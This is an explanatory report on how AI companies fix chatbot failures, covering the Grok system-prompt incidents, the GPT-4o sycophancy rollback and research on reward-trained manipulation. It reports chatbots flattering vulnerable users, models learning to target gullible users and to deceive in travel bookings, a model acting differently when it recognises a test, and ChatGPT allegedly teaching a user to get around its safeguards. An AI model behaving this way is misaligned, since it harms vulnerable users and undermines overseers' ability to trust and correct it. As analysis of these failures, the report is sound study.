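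Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude for sensitive conversations. The rewards are based on people's feedback on how Claude should act and on data that Anthropic generates from its ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts help decide which behaviours to encourage.

For its longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the user's personality, aims and tactics. One Claude model plays that user, and another has to respond appropriately throughout the conversation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives these results for suicide and self-harm:

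| Model | Single risky message, no system prompt | Whole conversation, no system prompt | Whole conversation on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

Testing only single messages would have made all three models look nearly perfect. The longer test reveals many more failures, but it is imprecise. If ±14 points is a standard 95% margin of error, it implies a sample of only about 50 conversations.

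The table also shows how a company can use a prompt while it works on retraining. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic said that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem and that it was also working to fix it through training. Three months later, Fable 5.1's score without the prompt was two points higher, well within the margin of error. Businesses that build products on Claude don't automatically get the Claude.ai prompt, so their users may still encounter the problem.

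In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better than older ones when a user was obviously in crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with fiction and roleplay about suicide. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that most models were also too willing to help with farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent.

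Real conversations also shaped this test, though Transluce never saw them. AI companies scanned a week of users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also helped Transluce study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that outside researchers usually test.

Models that recognise a test could still behave differently with real users. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect its behaviour. Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. Replaying real conversations may reduce the problem because they look less artificial, but a model might recognise those as tests too.

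### What companies don't disclose

OpenAI says it used data from real conversations to measure problems before the October update. It doesn't say whether it also trained the model on any of those conversations, how many ideal replies the clinicians wrote, or how it divided the work between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It describes its challenge sets as "representative of challenging examples from production data", so they could contain users' actual words, edited versions or invented conversations based on them.

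Anthropic says it tests new models on chats submitted through its feedback button, but it is less clear about how many of those chats, if any, it uses for training on mental health. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods for Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Companies have some good reasons for this secrecy. Publishing real conversations could expose the people in them, and publishing a challenge set would let later models learn its answers. A company could still publish totals, such as how many reported conversations it used for training and how many it kept for tests. Without those totals, the sister who sent in photographs of the radio chat can't tell how likely her report is to change the model.

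## When do companies change rules, prompts or accounts instead?

A company that can't wait for retraining can instead edit the model's instructions, send some messages to a different model, restrict a feature or ban a user. Engineers can reverse most of these changes within hours if they cause problems. They can also limit a change to one group, such as teenagers, whereas retraining changes the model for everyone who uses it.

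Companies may also choose such a repair for reasons other than speed. The fault may lie in the chatbot's instructions, in which case retraining would fix the wrong thing. Or the company may decide that the user is the problem and ban them. A ban can be right, but it doesn't change what the chatbot will tell the next person who asks the same questions.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that a software update on 7 July had restored old instructions that should no longer have been in use. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI switched off the bot on X.

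xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which removal stops the fault. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever users had already said in the thread, including hate speech. A similar instruction could do harm in a private chat. If a chatbot matched the tone of the man who hears messages in radio playlists, it would sound more excited as he did.

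xAI deleted the old instructions and said that the fault was independent of the underlying model. There is some evidence for this. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the various system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, while a version for businesses that ran without those edits was much more neutral. But Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the prompts could not override everything the model had learned. The weights also determine how a model responds to a bad instruction. A model with stronger training against hate speech might have received the same three lines and stayed civil.

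The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told her that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. xAI removed the line, but by 15 July the prompt again allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

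That week xAI also edited a prompt to repair another fault. Its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", as Willison (2025) reported. The company also said it intended to correct the behaviour in the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Editing the prompt first is sensible, provided that the company then corrects the model.

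### What xAI had promised in May

Grok's prompt had already caused two public failures that year. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI removed it after users noticed. On 14 May, someone changed the prompt without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI fixed this within a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

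xAI admitted that the person who made the May change had got around its review process, and it promised three new controls, as VentureBeat reported. The July incident tested all of them less than two months later. The first was to publish Grok's prompts. However, the programmer Simon Willison found that a line xAI blamed for the July incident did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

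| Promise in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Publish the system prompts so that the public can review every change | The public could see the new "politically incorrect" line, but not all of the text that xAI later blamed |
| Prevent employees from changing the prompt without review | The old instructions came in through a software update, not an edit to the prompt |
| Have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock | xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the bot kept running until about 3 p.m. |

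The second promise was a narrow procedural fix. It covered employees editing the prompt, but other software could still add text to what Grok received. Testing the whole system, including all of its instructions, on provocative posts before every software update would have been a better control. xAI said after July that it had added new checks before release.

xAI is still more open about its prompts than most of its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits the company with regularly releasing the full text, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable for their leading models. Anthropic publishes prompts for Claude and has promised to log changes to them.

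Grok's replies on X are also public, so thousands of people could see the fault within hours. If the same instructions had reached a chatbot that people use in private, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

### Sending distressed users to another model

Companies can also use routing to change the model for a single message, whereas a prompt edit changes the instructions for everyone. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with distressed users, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. The announcement came a week after the parents of Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide.

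This repair is appealing because the better model already exists. OpenAI could use it for the few conversations that seemed to need it and keep a quicker, cheaper model for the rest. But that model may not stay the better one. In OpenAI's November tests, the retrained GPT-5 Instant did far better on mental health than the reasoning version of GPT-5, so a company has to keep checking that its router still sends these conversations to the better model.

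A router that checks only for acute distress, the example OpenAI gave, can miss a user who is happy in a delusion, as can AI judges that search for worsening moods. Such a router might have left Allan Brooks talking to the model that was agreeing with him.

### Limits for teenagers

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. Stricter rules for the chatbot's replies would be on by default. Parents cannot read the conversations. OpenAI says trained reviewers also assess signs of distress before it sends an alert.

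These alerts could help in a case like Raine's, in which the chatbot allegedly discouraged a teenager from telling his family. But the parent has to set up the link first, and a teenager can avoid it by using another account. To rely less on parents, OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a mode that starts automatically when the company knows or suspects that a user is under 18. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, supports separate treatment for minors but asks for evidence that the protections work.

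Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, set a much blunter limit, based on age. In October 2025, after several families had sued it over harm to their children, including deaths, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it allowed them no more than two hours of these chats a day. The company can apply this ban without a classifier that recognises dangerous conversations or a model that answers them well, but it must know which users are under 18. The ban also ends conversations that were doing no harm.

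### When the rule itself is wrong

A chatbot can give a harmful reply that follows the company's rules. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of the internal guidelines that Meta's staff and contractors used to decide which chatbot replies were acceptable. The guidelines permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

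Ordinary monitoring would struggle to find such a fault in the guidelines, because a reviewer who applied them correctly would pass the conversation, and a classifier trained on that reviewer's decisions would learn to pass it too. In this case, outsiders had to point out that the standard itself was unacceptable.

Meta deleted the passages quickly, but that did not change the weights of any model already trained under the old guidelines. Later that month the company said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers. It also restricted which AI characters teenagers could use, and this restriction could take effect while the training continued.

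OpenAI also added to its written rules in December 2025, when it introduced an updated Model Spec for users under 18 alongside GPT-5.2, according to *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025).

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and herself, according to authorities cited in Fortune (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

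Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

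Sources at OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that they had recommended warning the authorities, but that the company's leaders decided against it. An OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute this, according to *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* (Christian, 2026).

The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, adds that OpenAI's own customer service has encouraged people to open new accounts after a ban. A ban may even make a dangerous person harder to watch, because the company can no longer monitor an account it had already connected with violence.

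In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter published by Tumbler RidgeLines (2026). He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

### When should a company call the police?

OpenAI refers a user to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a person may plan violence without telling ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing. She said that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company described the same criteria publicly in April 2026 but had adopted them earlier. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary dated the change to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked for the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter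 would be flagged to police today* (2026).

The date matters because the letter came only 16 days after the shooting. If OpenAI loosened its criteria several months earlier, it did so while the user was still alive and her case was in its records. Applying the new criteria to old cases might have led it to call the police in time. Nothing in O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI had done this. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged over the past year. Engineers rerun old failures on a new model for a similar reason.

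A looser threshold for referring users to the police also means more referrals of people who would have hurt nobody. OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers, so these are invented. Suppose that reviewers examine 10,000 worrying accounts a year and that ten of those users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 50 users, including four of the ten. Under a looser rule, they refer 400, including eight of the ten. That is four more attackers, but also 346 more people who would have hurt nobody, or about 87 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that ratio to prevent a school shooting, but a visit from the police can do serious harm to someone who was writing a crime novel or venting.

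In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, opposes lower thresholds for reporting users to the police. He fears that they would encourage companies to monitor users more closely, and that the duty to report could spread to email and text messages. He would first require companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make, and let the government set uniform rules if those standards proved too strict. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national minimum threshold now because he doesn't trust companies to set their own.

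OpenAI has begun to publish some figures. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to release a Community Safety Report in early 2027. To judge whether its threshold for referrals is right, outsiders would also need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered, what the police found and how many violent users the company missed.

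### What the chatbot had been willing to say

For months, the public debate over Tumbler Ridge was mostly about whether OpenAI should have called the police, which is a separate question from whether ChatGPT had answered the user badly. A company can handle a dangerous user correctly and still have a model that would help the next one, or it can fail to report someone whose requests the model had properly refused.

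In September 2026, the journalist Mark Follman published some of the chats in *Mother Jones*. His reporting, also in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), alleges that the chatbot gave the shooter advice. It had also taught her how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Better replies might not have prevented the shooting, but replies like these would be a fault in the product whatever the user went on to do.

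The table separates what OpenAI has described doing about users from what it has described doing about ChatGPT's replies.

| Date | Decisions about users | Changes to ChatGPT's replies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Bans the account without calling the police | None mentioned in O'Leary's account |
| February 2026 | Promises direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return | Promises more emphasis on calming users down and directing them to local help |
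| April 2026 | Describes its flexible referral criteria | Says ChatGPT is better at recognising subtle warning signs across long conversations |
| July 2026 | Begins alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence | None reported with this change |
| October 2026 | Announces that it may pause accounts after ending several chats about violence | Announces new limits on information about weapons and past attacks |

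O'Leary doesn't mention anyone checking in June 2025 whether ChatGPT had broken OpenAI's rules for the model. If the flagged chats contained bad replies, engineers could have begun repairing the model eight months before the shooting. Companies could avoid missing such faults by having reviewers record separate verdicts on the user and the chatbot for every flagged conversation.

The limits OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 deal more directly with ChatGPT's replies. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, even if the information is available elsewhere. It will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Teenagers will not get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if the question looks harmless. People can still ask how an attack affected a community and how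 to spot warning signs. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence.

The limits on information about past attacks apply whatever reason the user gives. A user can't get around them by claiming to be a novelist, but they will also stop a historian who asks in good faith. The limits leave OpenAI with less to judge in each conversation, though its systems must still recognise a pattern that may develop slowly before ending a chat for fixation.

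Outsiders may not soon learn how well these limits match the original failure. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces 37 lawsuits from families affected by the shooting and another from the province of British Columbia. The company is also contesting a demand from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026).

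## What did the GPT-4o rollback show about training on user feedback?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The evidence suggests that the model got worse for its users partly because OpenAI had trained it on what users liked. Companies rarely explain how a model's training went wrong, but OpenAI published two post-mortems on this update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed current and former employees about it for The New York Times.

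### Four days in April

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For the next one, engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred a version that staff called HH, and they came back to it more often.

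Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day.

Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

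By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It edited the system prompt that night and began the day-long rollback on Monday. Free users got the older model back first, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

### Why the tests didn't stop it

The GPT-4o update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also used these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training had taught the model to flatter people to get a thumbs-up, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test.

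None of the tests OpenAI ran before a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made them part of its release process.

Accounts differ on how clearly the human testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI knew that some of its experts had doubts and gave more weight to the favourable ratings, which it later called "the wrong call".

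### How a small change in weights can tip the balance

In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose that a model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

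honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two are equal when w = 0.375, so flattery wins once approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight.

Training doesn't simply pick the winner, however. How far it shifts the model towards higher-scoring replies depends on how strongly the company trains it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for this. With only two possible replies, it becomes:

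new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

The score gap is the flattering reply's score minus the honest reply's score, and β is the strength of the training. The table uses two assumed values, a 20% rate of flattery before training and a β of 30.

| Weight on approval | Honest reply's score | Flattering reply's score | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.4% |
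| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 4% |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 83% |

Changes to training that look safe separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that user approval starts at 20% of the weight and two changes each add ten percentage points. With either change alone, the model flatters users 4% of the time, still much less than before training. With both, it flatters them 31% of the time. OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately and then combines them. It said the changes in the April update, which also involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but might together have tipped the model towards sycophancy.

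Shapira and colleagues also show that comparing average scores can be misleading. If a few flattering replies have extremely high scores, strong training can make flattery more common even when honest replies score better on average. But training has little flattery to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Rewards that favoured agreement were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every setup the researchers tried.

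OpenAI's explanation fits this theory, but outsiders can't confirm it. The company hasn't published the weights it used or shown what happens when it trains the same model without the thumbs data. The ratings also may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

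### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Its replies may well still have been better than HH's, and OpenAI described them as "more balanced".

OpenAI could have gone back further, but it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

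The best-known cases also show that withdrawing HH could not have solved the whole problem, because people had harmful conversations with ChatGPT before and after the few days when HH was its default model. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out, and Allan Brooks's delusional conversation took place in May, after the rollback.

A rollback also does not undo what a chatbot has already told people. If someone continued an old chat after the rollback, the restored model would have received the faulty model's praise as part of the conversation, and it may have continued in the same tone. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told affected users that the replies they received came from a faulty model.

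OpenAI retrained its models to address sycophancy more fully. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 says that editing prompts affects replies less than changing post-training does, so the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early tests, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer for free users and 75% rarer for paying users.

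The results with real users are better evidence that the repair worked, but they were preliminary, and OpenAI didn't say how common sycophantic replies had been before. The company also compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH, so the improvement is in addition to whatever the rollback achieved.

### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

The two post-mortems contained about a dozen promises. The table covers the main ones.

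| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Done for GPT-5 |
| Train models to be less sycophantic | Done for GPT-5 |
| Let users choose between several default personalities | Done in August 2025 |
| Improve automated tests and A/B tests | Mostly done for automated tests; less is public about A/B tests |
| Explain each update, including its known limitations | Partly done; OpenAI published detailed scores for the October 2025 update, but only after releasing it |
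| Block a launch over problems with behaviour, including personality | Unclear whether tone alone has ever blocked one |
| Give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | OpenAI says it changed how it uses feedback, but not how |
| Take testers' impressions more seriously, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early | Hard to check from outside |

Promises about a feature or a published score are the easiest to check. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that ChatGPT gained four optional personalities when GPT-5 came out. These give users more choice but are a weak safeguard, since someone who enjoys flattery can choose a friendlier one.

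Since October 2025, OpenAI's release tests have also included emotional reliance, which the company was studying outside the release process that April. According to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI keeps monitoring the categories in its challenge sets after launch. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomed the card's greater attention to results from real traffic.

Another new method might have caught HH before its release. In *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation*, the blogger ngloverr describes a June 2026 paper in which OpenAI replayed 1.3 million real conversations, without identifying details, to a candidate model. Staff could then look for changes in its behaviour before anyone used it. Unlike an A/B test, this doesn't depend on whether users like the replies, though someone still has to decide which changes are bad.

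The promise to let bad behaviour block a launch is harder to assess. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. That test can stop a launch, but the card presents it as protection against harmful cyber actions. HH's fault was its tone. To block it, OpenAI would have had to delay a popular update because a few experienced people disliked how it sounded.

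OpenAI has disclosed the least about how it now uses feedback. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It says that OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. But HH, the update OpenAI rolled back, also did well on daily returns. In October 2025, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

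According to the GPT-5 system card, the router that chose which model answered a user also still learned partly from how often users preferred a response. If that signal had too much weight, the router could learn to send a user with delusions to whichever model agreed with them most.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has published results from testing the weighting problem with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Users sent at least a million prompts to each version of the chatbot.

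| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, and when hearts had the highest weight in training, it sometimes did so over and over while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart offers encouragement and a list of resources, but leaves out the original model's question about what is on the user's mind.

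The safety scores also fell, by about the same amount in both versions. The heart predictor was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Hearts increased most in roleplay, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially likely to want agreement.

The highest weight gained only 280 hearts per million replies and greatly lowered the model's overall helpfulness score. Han and colleagues preferred the lower weight, which reduced helpfulness less and didn't produce the repeated goodbyes. The weights aren't directly comparable with the 37.5% in the earlier example, because the researchers used a separate set of prompts for each reward.

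### When only a few users are vulnerable

Even a low weight on ratings could be risky if the model learns to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model from Meta that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another model playing the user.

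In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them, while others preferred sensible advice. Each conversation included background that might suggest the user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving the other 98% good advice.

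This would be hard to detect in an A/B test. If a model normally gets a thumbs-up on half of its rated replies, and encouraging the vulnerable 2% of users raises their approval to 90%, overall approval rises from 50% to 50.8%, so the harmful version looks slightly better. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the retrained model scored no differently from the original.

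The researchers tried two repairs. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. A company that relied on those scores would have thought the repair had worked.

Second, another model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it had a side effect when the chatbot was booking travel and the booking system failed. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble recognising this subtler manipulation.

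These experiments show what can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. For example, simulated users who took the chatbot's harmful advice then had a good experience, so they rated it higher. But several of Google's Gemma models behaved similarly, so the results didn't depend on one unusual model.

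The finding about small groups also gives companies a reason to break down their results by topic, since an overall figure doesn't show differences between topics. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of Claude conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

### What ratings are good for

A company that ignored ratings altogether would lose a cheap way of finding bad replies. The best public evidence comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in the United States in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) asked paid workers to judge replies that users had already rated. Three workers judged each reply, and the majority verdict was used.

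| User's rating | Replies that the workers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up added little information, because most unrated replies were good too. A thumbs-down with a reason was much more useful. About 62% of the replies that users called off topic were bad, compared with 17.5% of unrated ones. Reviewers would therefore find faults much faster by starting with thumbs-down replies than by reading chats at random.

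User ratings were less useful as direct training data. The researchers trained a classifier to tell good replies from bad ones. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on about 94,000 user ratings, and 88.8% of the time when trained on about 23,000 judgments from paid workers. Combining the two, after removing unreliable ratings, raised accuracy to 89.2%, so the user ratings added very little to the paid judgments.

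The researchers then trained a classifier on both kinds of judgment and existing safety data, used it to label many more replies, and trained the chatbot on those labels. People judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, up from 85.3%. However, the workers were mainly looking for replies that were irrelevant, confusing or offensive. A warm, fluent reply that agreed with a delusion could have passed, so these results don't show that the method prevents sycophancy.

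Some users also give dishonest ratings. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages when half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate on test messages was 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced the error rate to 19%, and also discarding every label from the users with the worst overall records reduced it to 12%.

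This filtering method raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls submitted only subtle unsafe messages and always called them safe. It also wouldn't solve the GPT-4o problem, because people who sincerely enjoy flattery aren't trolls. The filter looks for users whose labels disagree with the predictions of a model trained on other users' labels. If most people like flattery, the filter could discard the few who keep giving it a thumbs-down.

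### Safer ways to train on them

Companies can check ratings before training a model on them. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that Meta planned to train in large batches rather than while people were chatting, which leaves time to inspect the data. The safest approach is to treat a thumbs-down as a reason to look at a conversation, and then have someone with better judgment decide what the reply should have been. Paid raters can also be fooled, but Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can't adapt its manipulation to that person's weaknesses.

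If a company uses approval as a reward, it can make approval count only when a reply is good enough in other ways. Han and colleagues suggest this as a repair for the goodbyes, with helpfulness as the condition. In the earlier example, suppose a reply had to score at least 0.7 on the main reward before approval counted. Approval would count for the honest reply, which scored 0.8, but not for the flattering one, which scored 0.5, so users' enthusiasm could no longer make up for the flattering reply's faults. The method depends on the main reward being right, and wouldn't help if that reward also gave the flattering reply 0.8.

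Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest change to training that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the example with a 50% weight on approval, the flattering reply scores 0.10 higher, so a penalty of 0.10 would keep flattery at 20%. A larger penalty would push it below 20%, but penalizing agreement with true beliefs too could teach the model to contradict people who are right. The method also needs a way to identify false beliefs that doesn't rely on the user's approval.

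## Why do repairs take so long?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but took more than six months to release an update that trained ChatGPT to respond better to people who became delusional or suicidal while using it. Executives received strange emails about such conversations in March 2025, and the update came out on 3 October.

Much of what outsiders know about this delay comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Approved sources may want to protect the company and anonymous ones may have a grievance, so it helps to know which kind of source made each claim.

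### From the first warnings to the last repair

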